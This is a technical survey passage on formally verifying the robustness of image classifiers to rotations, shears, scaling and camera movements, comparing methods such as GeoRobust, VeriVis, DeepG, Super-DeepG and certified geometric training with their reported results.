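Zhang and colleagues report no incorrect results on a large set of problems from SoundnessBench, a collection of test problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers. They offer this as evidence that errors are rare. The test is fairly demanding, because a method that often overlooked failures should have missed some of the hidden counterexamples. If a method gives 1,000 correct positive answers and no wrong ones, its error rate on similar problems is below 0.3 percent with 95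 percent confidence. The result is weaker evidence about ImageNet classifiers and video networks, where no sound verifier can supply the right answers for comparison.

Cohen and colleagues call H²V "unsound", which is fair for results outside the soundness conditions but too harsh for results that meet them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, two of the three people who developed H²V, had also worked with Batten and colleagues on a provably sound method that bounds pixel values. They knew the stricter approach well, so they seem to have chosen an estimated constant deliberately, giving up certainty so that the method would scale.

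### The case for using estimates anyway

The strongest argument for GeoRobust and H²V is that they work on large networks. The largest network in the deterministic proofs by Cohen and colleagues has seven layers and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. GeoRobust and H²V can search a ResNet152 or a vision transformer on full ImageNet photographs. Apart from random smoothing, the usual alternative for such networks is to measure accuracy under attack, which does not indicate how much lower the margin might go.

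The comparisons with grid search also count in favour of GeoRobust. In all twelve described earlier, the share of images with a positive estimated bound was no higher than the share that survived the grid search. If GeoRobust's bounds were often wrongly positive, its share should have been higher in some of them. But overly cautious estimates for some images could offset a few wrong positives in these totals, and a grid can miss the same narrow dips as GeoRobust.

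Narrow dips rarely matter when transformations are random. A camera that tilts at random within a range of 54 degrees will hit a dip 0.2 degree wide less than 0.4 percent of the time. But simple sampling supports this kind of claim better than an estimated Lipschitz bound does. If a network correctly classifies 300 randomly rotated copies of a picture, one can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on less than 1 percent of the range. Sampling requires no Lipschitz constant, and its chance of error is known. Narrow dips matter more when an opponent looks for the worst transformation, because a single dip is enough, although an opponent who can only query the network would also have trouble finding it.

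### Searching with a proved constant

A proved Lipschitz constant would remove the guesswork. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska present DeepGO, a program that uses such a constant, in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). For a single parameter, DeepGO computes lower bounds that converge to the true minimum, much as Shubert's method does. At every stage, it bounds the remaining error from above and below.

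When there are several parameters, DeepGO nests one search inside another. For example, with an angle and a scaling factor, the outer search picks an angle, an inner search finds the worst scaling factor for that angle, and the outer search uses the result as the angle's value. If every search took 50 queries, two parameters would need 2,500 queries and four would need 6.25 million.

The number of queries depends on the parameters and the constant but not directly on the size of the network. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), DeepGO could work with the leading networks of its time, but the number of input dimensions limited it. This limit is severe when each pixel is a dimension. Rotations, shears and shifts suit the method better because they have few parameters.

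The harder problem is that DeepGO needs the constant in advance. Wang and colleagues object that it is difficult to obtain in practice. Computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so a proof has to use a larger one.

The simplest way to get such a constant is to multiply the constants of the layers. This is quick even for a large network, but the result is usually too high because different layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer multiplies a first number by 3 and a second by 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3. Each layer has the constant 3, so their product is 9, but the two layers together multiply both numbers by only 1.5. The product is therefore six times too high. If each of 50 layers made the product another 1.5 times too high, the final constant would be about 600 million times too high.

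Overestimating the constant keeps the search sound but can make it impractical. With four parameters, a constant ten times too high requires about 10,000 times as many queries. Batten and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues avoid this by proving constants only for the transformed pixel values and using a separate verifier for the network.

### Checking a finite list of images

A search needs no constant if the transformation can produce only finitely many images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a program called VeriVis, which relies on rounding. When a rotation moves a pixel between grid positions, VeriVis rounds the coordinates to the nearest whole numbers and copies the pixel's value without averaging.

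As an image of 3 by 3 pixels rotates about its centre at (0, 0), the pixel that starts at (1, 0) reaches a vertical coordinate of 0.5 at 30 degrees, and its rounded position jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 1). At 60 degrees its horizontal coordinate falls below 0.5, and the rounded position jumps to (0, 1). Between these two angles the rounded position stays the same.

Each of the other pixels has its own list of such angles. The angles on all the pixels' lists are the critical parameter values, and the whole image stays the same between two neighbouring ones. A program that checks one angle for every distinct image has therefore checked all the angles in the range.

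If a pixel at $(i, j)$ crosses a rounding line at $(i', j')$, the critical angle is

$$\arccos\frac{i\,i' + j\,j'}{\sqrt{i^2+j^2}\,\sqrt{i'^2+j'^2}}.$$

Pei and colleagues print $ij + i'j'$ in the numerator. This must be a misprint, because the formula then gives 64 degrees for a crossing that occurs at 30 degrees.

VeriVis's choice of test angles can also miss some images. It tests the crossing angles themselves, where the image depends on how the program rounds a half. Suppose one pixel's coordinate falls through 0.5 at 1.0 degree, another's rises through 0.5 at 1.2 degrees, and the program rounds halves up. At 1.0 degree neither pixel has jumped, and at 1.2 degrees both have. VeriVis doesn't test the image in between, where only the first has jumped. Testing an angle between each pair of neighbouring crossings, as well as both ends of the range, would cover these images without making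 the list of test angles much longer.

The length of the list depends on the size of the image but not on its content. For an image of $N$ pixels, the length grows at most in proportion to $N^2$ for rotation and scaling and to $N^3$ for shear. For rotations between −2 and 2 degrees, Pei and colleagues count at most 95,496 angles, on average 0.00004 degree apart, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and at most 225,552 for one of 299 by 299, although the paper's introduction gives the smaller number for the larger image. For the smaller image, shear factors between −0.01 and 0.01 give 250,000 combinations and scaling by up to 1 percent gives 244,036, because the horizontal and vertical factors vary independently in both transformations.

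### What VeriVis found on ImageNet networks

Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on six ImageNet classifiers. They counted a violation whenever the network's top label for a transformed picture differed from its top label for the original, even if the original label was wrong. This differs from a test of the margin, because a picture that the network always mislabels in the same way has no violations. The table gives the average number of violations per picture over ten pictures, with the share of the full list in brackets.

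| Network | Rotation up to 2 degrees | Shear up to 0.01 | Scaling up to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8,783 (9.2%) | 711 (0.3%) | 20,863 (8.5%) |
| VGG-19 | 25,308 (26.5%) | 61,593 (24.6%) | 2,456 (1.0%) |
| MobileNet | 11,459 (12.0%) | 10 (0.004%) | 1,240 (0.5%) |
| ResNet50 | 9,758 (10.2%) | 6,224 (2.5%) | 47,312 (19.4%) |
| Xception | 10,604 (4.7%) | 63,614 (7.9%) | 13,684 (1.7%) |
| Inception v3 | 45,643 (20.2%) | 724 (0.1%) | 369 (0.05%) |

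The differences between networks mean little, because a single fragile picture can add up to 25,000 to an average in the shear column for VGG-19. MobileNet's result for shear is more informative because it shows that very rare failures occur in real networks. The ten pictures had about 100 violations in total among 2.5 million combinations. If a picture has 10 violations in a list of 250,000, a program that draws 2,000 entries at random will miss all of them 92 percent of the time. However, rounding to whole pixels makes the image change in jumps, which may produce more of these rare failures than smooth interpolation would.

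VeriVis can also prove robustness. If it checks a complete list and finds no violations for a picture, that picture is safe over the whole range. It has an advantage over proofs in exact arithmetic because it runs the real network, including its rounding errors. Pei and colleagues report that they verified 31.7 percent of images on average. That figure matches their results for MobileNet on 100,000 pictures under median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, so it does not measure robustness to rotation or shear. They note that fewer images pass when the list is longer.

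Checking one picture on VGG-19, the slowest of the six, took 12 minutes for rotation and 31 minutes for shear on a laptop with a graphics processor. That is feasible for a few pictures and narrow ranges. For combined transformations, VeriVis checks every combination of their critical values. Shifts of up to 10 pixels have 400 critical values, and combining them with rotation and scaling would produce about 9 trillion images. At VGG-19's 5.9 milliseconds per image, checking them all would take about 1,700 years.

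The proof also depends on copying pixel values instead of averaging them. With bilinear interpolation, an output pixel's value changes gradually as the image rotates. If the program rounds the result to one of 256 brightness levels, the list is still finite, but it can be up to about 255 times as long, and its critical angles depend on the picture. GeoRobust passes the interpolated values to the network without rounding, so in principle almost every angle gives a different image. A proof for copied pixels does not apply to interpolated images either. At a sharp edge between black and white, a source position 0.49 pixel from the centre of the black pixel gives a value of 0 when the program copies the nearest pixel and 0.49 when it interpolates.

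## How can every transformed image be enclosed at once?

Bilinear interpolation can produce infinitely many images, so a program cannot use VeriVis's method of checking each one. It can instead compute an enclosure, a set that contains all of them, and pass it to a network verifier, which tries to prove that the network labels every image in the set correctly. If the verifier succeeds, the proof is deterministic. The enclosure has to be tight because extra images in it can make the proof fail.

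### A range for each pixel

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value. A program can find these bounds by computing a range at every step of the transformation. For a rotation, the range of angles gives ranges for the sine and cosine, which give ranges for the source position, the interpolation weights and finally the pixel value.

This calculation loses precision at each step because it ignores how the quantities depend on one another. Suppose a source position moves between two neighbouring pixels that both have the value 0.6. The interpolated value is always 0.6, because the two weights add up to 1. The calculation lets each weight vary separately between 0 and 1, so it gets a range from 0 to 1.2.

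In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) tried to keep more of these links. Their program, Semantify-NN, adds the transformation as extra network layers in front of the classifier. The image is built into these layers, leaving the angle as the only input. Verifiers designed for pixel noise can then treat the range of angles as noise on a single number.

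Bounding a transformation with straight lines works well for changes of hue, saturation or lightness, which a few straight-line pieces can describe exactly. Rotation is harder because the weight with which one original pixel contributes to one output pixel is zero at most angles, rises to as much as 1 within a narrow range, and falls back to zero. A verifier encloses this bump between two straight lines. If the range of angles covers the whole bump, the lower line must stay at or below zero and the upper line must clear the peak, so the two lines barely constrain the weight. Mohapatra and colleagues found the lines very loose even over 2 degrees, and they estimate that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would take about 40,000 separate pieces.

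They also give a reason why no verifier of this kind can cover a wide range in one run. If the verifier uses the same straight-line bounds to prove that the network labels two images correctly, the proof also covers every weighted average of the two. The average of a handwritten 1 rotated by −30 degrees and the same 1 rotated by 30 degrees looks like an X, and there is no reason to expect the network to label it as a 1. The same limit applies to DeepG and the other methods described below, because their enclosures are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of any two of their images. These methods must therefore split a wide range of rotations into smaller ranges, however precise their bounds are.

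Running the verifier on 40,000 pieces would take too long, so Semantify-NN builds one set of straight-line bounds for all the pieces together. To do this, it computes the range of each neuron's input separately for every piece and then merges the ranges. The next table gives the average angle, in degrees, up to which the proofs held for 200 test images per network. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

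| Network | 1 piece | 10 pieces with shared bounds | Half-degree ranges, each with 100 shared pieces | Harmful angle found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.63 | 2.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.17 | 0.65 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.7 | 30.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.041 | 0.21 | 31.5 | 33.4 |

The gain is very large, but the pieces in the fourth column are only 0.005 degrees wide. Mohapatra and colleagues also tested each image against just one randomly chosen wrong class, so the angle that is safe against all wrong classes would be the same or smaller.

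### Fitting a line and shifting it

Balunović and colleagues avoid the step-by-step losses by treating the whole transformation, including interpolation, as a single function. Their program, DeepG, bounds each pixel's value above and below with straight-line functions of the transformation parameter. With two or more parameters, the lines become planes or higher-dimensional equivalents.

Let $p(\theta)$ be the value of one output pixel at the angle $\theta$. DeepG first draws $P$ random angles and computes the pixel's value at each. It then looks for the line $w\theta + b$ that lies as close as possible below the sampled values:

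$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\bigl(p(\theta_k) - w\theta_k - b\bigr) \quad\text{with}\quad w\theta_k + b \le p(\theta_k) \text{ for every } k.$$

Linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints, solves this exactly. The pixel's value may still fall below the line between the samples, so the line is not yet a valid bound. In the second step, DeepG computes an upper limit on how far the line rises above the true value anywhere in the range, and in the third, it lowers the line by that amount. It finds the upper line in the same way.

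Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with one pixel of an MNIST digit rotated by between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). They sample five angles, from 0.1 to 0.7 radians, and obtain the line $1.07 - 0.9\theta$. In the second step, they calculate that the line exceeds the pixel's value by at most 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10.

| Angle (radians) | Pixel value | Fitted line | Line after the shift |
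|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 1 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.785 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The fitted line is too high at both ends of the range, where there were no samples. At 0 radians it exceeds 1, the highest possible pixel value, and at π/4 radians (45 degrees) it is 0.06 above the true value. After the shift, it lies below the pixel's value at every angle in the range. An interval's lower bound for this pixel could be no higher than 0.30 at any angle, while the shifted line is at 0.88 for a rotation of 0.1 radians.

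DeepG limits the excess by using a proved Lipschitz constant to search for its maximum. It divides the range of transformation parameters into smaller ranges, each with an upper bound on the excess, and keeps splitting the one with the highest bound until no bound exceeds the largest excess found by more than the tolerance. This resembles the search methods described earlier, but it is applied to the value of a single pixel instead of the network's margin.

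### Why a pixel's constant is easier to bound than a network's

The value of a rotated pixel depends on the angle in only two stages: the angle determines the source position, and the source position determines the interpolated value. If $(u, v)$ is the source position and $I$ the interpolated image, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = v\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial u} - u\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}.$$

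As in the argument for GeoRobust, the size of the image limits the first factor in each product, and the second factor is at most 1. In an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels, $|u| + |v|$ is at most 27, so no pixel's value can change faster than 27 per radian, or 0.47 per degree, whatever the picture shows.

For a particular picture the limit is usually much lower. The program knows which cells between the pixel centres the source position can cross, so it can use the actual differences between neighbouring pixels in those cells, which are all zero in a uniform black background. The function has kinks where the source position passes from one cell to the next, but Batten and colleagues prove that the steepest slope found where the function is smooth is also a valid constant across the kinks.

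The excess is the difference between the line and the pixel's value, so its Lipschitz constant also includes the slope of the line. The computed constant is still within a small factor of the true rate of change. DeepG doesn't need a constant for the network, where overestimates would multiply from layer to layer, because a separate verifier handles the network.

### From pixel bounds to a proof

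DeepG passes the pixel bounds to a verifier named DeepPoly, which can use the fact that all pixels depend on the same angle. Suppose two pixels become brighter as a parameter $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1, and the margin is the first pixel minus the second. The first is at least $0.48 + 0.3\theta$ and the second at most $0.32 + 0.3\theta$, so the margin is at least 0.16 for every $\theta$. Interval bounds would show only that the first pixel is at least 0.48 and the second at most 0.62, so the lower bound on the margin would be −0.14 and the proof would fail.

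A real network also contains nonlinear units, most commonly ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. If the input's whole range lies on one side of zero, the unit is linear over that range and the verifier loses no precision. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the verifier bounds the output from above with a straight line that rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, this bound is 0.75, while the true output is 0. These gaps add up from layer to layer, so a tight enclosure matters more in a deeper network.

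Balunović and colleagues tested 100 images for each setting. The MNIST networks had three layers and 9,618 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 networks had four layers and 45,216 neurons. The table compares DeepG with interval bounds. Percentages are of the images that the network classified correctly before any transformation.

| Images | Transformations | Interval bounds | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30 degrees | 7.1 | 87.8 |
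| MNIST | Translation up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | Shear, rotation and scaling of 2 (percent or degrees), slight change of contrast and brightness | 1.0 | 72.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Scaling up to 20 percent | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10 degrees | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 2 degrees with shear up to 2 percent | 0.0 | 54.2 |

Interval bounds certify almost no images when two parameters vary together. Balunović and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, which uses bounds that are linear in the parameters but still bounds each operation of the transformation separately. For shears of up to 10 percent, this method certified 12 percent of images, compared with 38 percent for DeepG and none for intervals. Most of DeepG's improvement over intervals therefore comes from bounding the whole transformation at once.

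A moderate number of samples is enough for the line fit, but the tolerance must not be too coarse. In a test with small rotations and scalings, DeepG certified 54.8 percent of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised the share to 96.5 percent and added only 0.1 second. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, DeepG certified 98.2 percent, but the calculation took 46.1 seconds instead of 1.2.

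DeepG also produced proofs for residual networks on CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 2 degrees. A small network with 312,000 neurons had an accuracy of 83.8 percent, and DeepG certified 91.1 percent of its correctly classified images. If the test images were typical, its certified accuracy was about 76 percent. For a ResNet18 with 558,000 neurons, DeepG certified 82.2 percent of the correctly classified images, but the network's accuracy was only 40.2 percent, so its certified accuracy was about 33 percent. Computing the pixel bounds took only 25 seconds on average, while the verifier needed 528 seconds per image for the smaller network and 1,652 for the ResNet18.

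### Bending the bounds

A single line fits badly when a pixel brightens and then darkens. In the shear example from the first section, the source of an output pixel in the top row moves from a pixel with value 0.2 to its left neighbour, with value 0.9. Suppose the next pixel to the left has value 0.3. As the shear factor goes from 0 to 0.129, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.3. An upper line cannot pass below the peak in the middle of the range, so its average height is at least 0.9. The best lower line rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the average gap between the two lines is 0.65.

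Batten and colleagues replace each line with several. The lower bound is the highest of the lower lines at each parameter value, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines:

$$\max_{j}\,(\underline{w}_j\theta + \underline{b}_j) \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \min_{j}\,(\overline{w}_j\theta + \overline{b}_j).$$

In the example, two upper lines that meet at the peak match the pixel's value exactly and reduce the average gap to 0.325. A second lower line would not help, because the highest of several lines can only bend upwards and the curve bends downwards. Splitting the range at the peak would eliminate the gap, but the verifier would then have to run twice.

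To find the lines, the method divides the range into parts, fits one line to the samples in each part, and requires every line to stay on the correct side of all samples across the range. It then shifts the combined bound as DeepG does. Batten and colleagues used two lines per bound. The advantage over single lines was greatest for curves with one sharp corner. For scaling, the advantage peaked at an enlargement of 25 percent and then shrank, because at larger enlargements a pixel's curve has many corners and the two lines must be almost parallel to stay on the correct side of them all.

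The bent bounds require a verifier that accepts them. Batten and colleagues used VENUS, which uses mixed-integer linear programming to examine whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive. In tests of a two-layer convolutional network on 50 MNIST digits, the share of digits proved robust rose from 20 to 48 percent for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 18 to 50 percent for a 20 percent shear. A single run of the verifier covered each range.

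The comparison with DeepG shows a smaller effect. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8 percent of the correctly classified images. Single-line bounds, verified with VENUS, certified 90.8 percent, and bent bounds 92.9 percent. For combined rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, the figures were 54.2, 65.0 and 66.0 percent. VENUS accounts for most of the CIFAR-10 gain, since the bent bounds added only one point. Both tests subdivided the parameter range, so each curve bends less within a subrange.

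### Super-DeepG: the best line without linear programming

DeepG solves a linear program for every pixel and then refines each pixel's range step by step. Neither task suits a graphics processor, which is fast when it can do many identical calculations at once. Super-DeepG, a program by Cohen and colleagues, replaces both tasks with fixed formulas.

For the line fit, they use the fact that the best lower line always touches at least one sample. If it touched none, the program could raise it slightly and bring it closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore tries every sample as a pivot. A line through the pivot stays below the samples to its right only if its slope is low enough, and below those to its left only if its slope is high enough. For the five samples of the MNIST pixel above, the limits are:

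| Pivot (radians) | Slope must be at least | Slope must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no limit | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −1.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −1.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.75 |
| 0.7 | −0.90 | no limit |

The limits contradict each other at each of the three middle pivots, so no valid line passes through any of them. A line through the pivot at 0.1 stays closest to the other samples if it falls as slowly as the limits allow, which gives a slope of −0.90. A line through the pivot at 0.7 stays closest if it falls as steeply as the limits allow, because that makes it highest on the left, and this slope is also −0.90. Both are DeepG's line, $1.07 - 0.9\theta$.

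The general rule is to take the lowest allowed slope if the pivot lies to the right of the samples' average angle, and the highest if it lies to the left. Cohen and colleagues reverse these two cases. Their version would choose the slope for the pivot at 0.7 using samples to its right, but there are none. The misprint does not invalidate the proofs, because the later shift makes any starting line valid.

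With $d$ parameters, the program tries every group of $d+1$ samples. For two parameters, ten samples give only 120 groups, but 1,000 would give 166 million. The method is practical because it needs few samples. In a test with MNIST rotations, using more than ten brought no significant improvement.

### The size of the mesh

For the shift, Super-DeepG divides the range into $N$ cells of equal width and computes the gap between the pixel's value and the line at every cell's centre. If the range has width $s$ and the gap has the Lipschitz constant $L$, the gap can fall by at most $Ls/(2N)$ between a centre and the edge of its cell. The program subtracts this amount from the lowest gap it has found, and shifts the line by the result. To keep the subtraction within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it needs

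$$N \ge \frac{L\,s}{2\,\varepsilon}$$

cells. For MNIST rotations, the largest constant among all pixels in the test images was $L$ = 29 per radian. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so a one-degree interval with a tolerance of 0.001 requires

$$N \ge \frac{29 \times 0.01745}{2 \times 0.001} \approx 253.$$

Cohen and colleagues list 247 cells, apparently because they round one degree to 0.017 radians, but use 250 in their runs. Using 250 raises the subtraction from 0.00100 to 0.00101, and the bounds remain sound because the program includes the full amount in the shift. The program can also compute a separate constant for each cell, which is often far below 29 and makes the shift smaller.

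A uniform mesh evaluates many cells that DeepG would skip. But 250 cells for each of 784 pixels are only 196,000 independent calculations, which a graphics processor can carry out almost at once. The mesh grows quickly with several parameters because the program divides each parameter's range into $N$ parts, so two parameters with 250 parts each need 62,500 cells.

### How much faster the proofs become

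Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG and Super-DeepG with equivalent settings on the first 100 test images of each collection. They used the networks of Balunović and colleagues, which were trained for robustness to noise as well as on transformed images, with a separate network for each kind of transformation. The table gives the share of images classified correctly without a transformation, the certified accuracy by deterministic proof, and the time per image in seconds. The third column gives the width of the pieces they divided the range into.

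| Images | Transformation | Piece | Correct | DeepG: proved / seconds | Super-DeepG: proved / seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30 degrees | 1° | 98 | 98 / 210.72 | 98 / 0.40 |
| MNIST | Scaling up to 2 percent | 4% | 100 | 98 / 4.25 | 99 / 0.16 |
| MNIST | Shear up to 2 percent | 4% | 100 | 98 / 4.30 | 100 / 0.16 |
| MNIST | Translation up to 1 pixel in each direction | 0.2 pixel | 99 | 98 / 460.93 | 98 / 1.34 |
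| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10 degrees | 1° | 74 | 65 / 2,389.70 | 65 / 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling up to 1 percent | 1% | 79 | 69 / 248.13 | 75 / 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shear up to 2 percent | 2% | 72 | 69 / 278.29 | 69 / 0.71 |

For MNIST rotations, Super-DeepG was 526 times as fast and proved robustness for every correctly classified image. Using only ten samples per pixel reduced the CIFAR-10 times further, to 1.90 seconds for rotation and 0.18 seconds for shear, with the same certified accuracy.

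The new formulas account for only part of the speedup, because DeepG ran on a processor with 20 cores and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor. Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG was also slower on their machine than in the original experiments. The two programs used different network verifiers, which may explain why Super-DeepG certified six more images for scaling on CIFAR-10. The comparison is still useful to someone who wants to verify a network, because DeepG has no version for graphics processors.

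Super-DeepG also works on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Cohen and colleagues used a network from VNN-COMP 2024 that had not been trained specifically for geometric robustness. The network correctly classified 59 of the first 100 test images.

| Transformation | Number of pieces | Certified accuracy by deterministic proof | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5 degrees | 500 | 18 percent | 3.73 |
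| Scaling up to 2 percent | 200 | 36 percent | 4.34 |
| Shear up to 2 percent | about 133 | 48 percent | 3.16 |

The order matches how far the pixels move, which is farthest for the rotation and least for the shear. Without results from an attack, it is unknown how many of the correctly classified images that lack a proof are misclassified under some transformation, and how many the network classifies correctly under all of them.

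Cohen and colleagues do not give the size of the competition network, although it is public. The Tiny ImageNet network whose layers they describe is a different one. Its five convolutional and two fully connected layers work out to about 17 million weights, almost all in the first fully connected layer.

### Smaller pieces, tighter proofs

Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens linear bounds faster than interval bounds. If a pixel's curve bends at a constant rate $c$ over a piece of width $s$, the gap between the best parallel lines above and below it is $cs^2/8$. Making the pieces six times narrower therefore makes the gap 36 times smaller, so a gap of 0.36 for a 6-degree piece becomes 0.01 for a 1-degree piece. An interval shrinks only in proportion to the width of the piece. For a pixel that changes by 0.47 per degree, the pieces would have to be about 0.02 degrees wide to keep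 its interval within 0.01. FGV, a verifier by Yang and colleagues that uses interval bounds, needs very many such pieces and compensates by processing them quickly.

When a piece contains a kink, the gap between its linear bounds also shrinks only in proportion to the piece's width, but narrow pieces are less likely to contain kinks. Inside the network, narrow pieces keep the inputs to more ReLU units on one side of zero, so the verifier can treat those units exactly.

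For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG proved robustness for 86 of 100 images when the range was split into 6-degree pieces, and for 98 when it was split into 1-degree pieces. Raising the number of mesh cells from 250 to 25,000 made much less difference. Narrower pieces help more because they allow a better-fitting line, whereas beyond a certain point a finer mesh only measures the line's error more accurately.

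The bent bounds of Batten and colleagues certify more images than Super-DeepG when the pieces are wide, but they take longer. Cohen and colleagues convert Batten and colleagues' published result to 91 of 100 images at 28.3 seconds per image, compared with 86 images at 1.14 seconds per image for Super-DeepG. With pieces of 1 degree, Super-DeepG certified 98 images at 0.40 seconds per image. The comparison is approximate because the times come from different computers. The width of the pieces is also uncertain, because Batten and colleagues describe ten pieces of 3 degrees, which would cover 30 degrees, while the range from −30 to 30 needs ten pieces of 6 degrees. They may have meant 3 degrees to either side.

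Batten and colleagues argue against dividing the parameter range into many pieces, because each piece needs its own pixel bounds and its own run of the verifier. This argument is strong when the verifier is VENUS, which took up to half an hour per image in some of their tests, but much weaker when it is a fast verifier on a graphics processor, at least with one parameter. With several parameters, the argument is strong again. Dividing the range from −30 to 30 degrees into one-degree pieces gives 60 of them, but 60 pieces for each of four parameters would make almost 13 million boxes. Cohen and colleagues report no results for combinations such as rotation with shear, although they note that the same mathematics covers them.

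### When the camera moves

Rotating or shearing a stored picture only approximates what happens when a camera moves. If a camera turns left, objects on one side of the picture grow and those on the other shrink. No combination of rotation, shear, scaling and translation can reproduce this effect. Durand and colleagues extend the pixel bounds to these changes in perspective.

For a flat surface such as a traffic sign or a runway, a homography describes how its image changes between two camera positions. This is a transformation that maps straight lines to straight lines. Each new coordinate is one linear expression divided by another, and the division accounts for distance, since faraway parts of the surface look smaller. The simplest case is yaw, a turn to the left or right. Let $f$ be the camera's focal length in pixels, $t$ the horizontal distance of an output pixel from the image centre,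 and $\psi$ the yaw angle. The formula of Durand and colleagues for the source column can be simplified to

$$t_0 = f\tan\!\left(\psi + \arctan\frac{t}{f}\right).$$

The inner angle is the direction in which the camera sees the output pixel, and the yaw is added to it. The tangent grows without limit as the sum approaches 90 degrees, so no Lipschitz constant exists for a range that includes this point. In the experiments, the sum would reach 90 degrees only at a yaw of 72 degrees or more. Within smaller ranges, the source position changes fastest at one of a few known angles, which the program can check directly. The program then fits and shifts bent bounds as Batten and colleagues do, and passes them to VENUS.

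The formulas assume a camera without lens distortion and a flat scene in which nothing hides anything else. The scene need not be flat if the camera only turns, because the camera's position stays the same. Some camera movements produce familiar transformations. Roll, a sideways tilt of the camera, rotates the image. If the camera looks straight ahead above flat ground, moving it sideways shears the image of the ground, and changing its height stretches that image vertically.

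Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three datasets, using networks from VNN-COMP. The rotations ranged from 0 to 5 degrees and the shifts from 0 to 1 metre. The table gives the percentage of images with a deterministic proof.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
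| Forward | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues say the results are better for roll and sideways movement because these are plain rotations and shears, which training often includes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because vertical movement is also simple in their formulas, just a stretch, yet only 24 percent of the CIFAR-10 images passed. The zeros for traffic signs partly reflect the limits of the verifier, which ran out of time in 178 of 600 cases. The distances in metres are also somewhat arbitrary, since their effect depends on an assumed camera height and focal length, neither of which applies to a handwritten digit.

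For yaw on MNIST, the share of images proved robust fell sharply as the range widened, from 76 percent at 1 degree to 57 percent at 3 degrees, 25 percent at 5 degrees and zero at 10 degrees. Splitting the range into smaller parts, which Durand and colleagues name as the usual remedy, would probably raise the figures for the larger angles.

The case study tests a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or go around. Its developers trained it on images from LARD, a collection of runway photographs and simulated views, without aiming for robustness. Verification proved the network robust to camera shifts of 10 centimetres on only 16 percent of the test images, and to turns of 1 degree on 1 percent.

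Yawing the camera by 1 degree changes the image a lot. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it moves the centre of the picture by 17 pixels, whereas rotating the picture by 1 degree leaves the centre in place. The result for shifts is more surprising because the image changes so little. With the same focal length and the camera 100 metres above the ground, flying 10 centimetres forward moves a point 500 pixels below the centre by only a quarter of a pixel. The network may be fragile even to such small changes, or it may be robust and the verifier failed to prove it.

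Camera movements also bring into view parts of the scene that the stored picture does not contain, so the program has to fill them with padding. Durand and colleagues compared five kinds of padding for yaw on CIFAR-10. The figures are again percentages of images with a proof.

| Yaw | Black | Grey | Repeated edge pixels | Mirror image | Opposite side of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 degrees | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
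| Up to 5 degrees | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Padding the image by repeating or mirroring its edge improves results by up to 9 points at 2.5 degrees, probably because it avoids a sharp artificial border, but makes little difference at 5 degrees. Even with mirrored padding, the traffic-sign networks received no proofs.

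## Can networks be trained so that the proofs succeed?

A verifier can prove one network robust and fail on another that is just as robust, because its bounds widen faster in the second. Training on transformed images does not prevent this. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated images. It classified 83.7 percent of the original test images correctly, but their verifier proved robustness to rotations of up to 10 degrees for only 0.04 percent of the test images. They therefore used the verifier's bounds in training, a method they call certified geometric training (CGT).

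### A verifier fast enough for training

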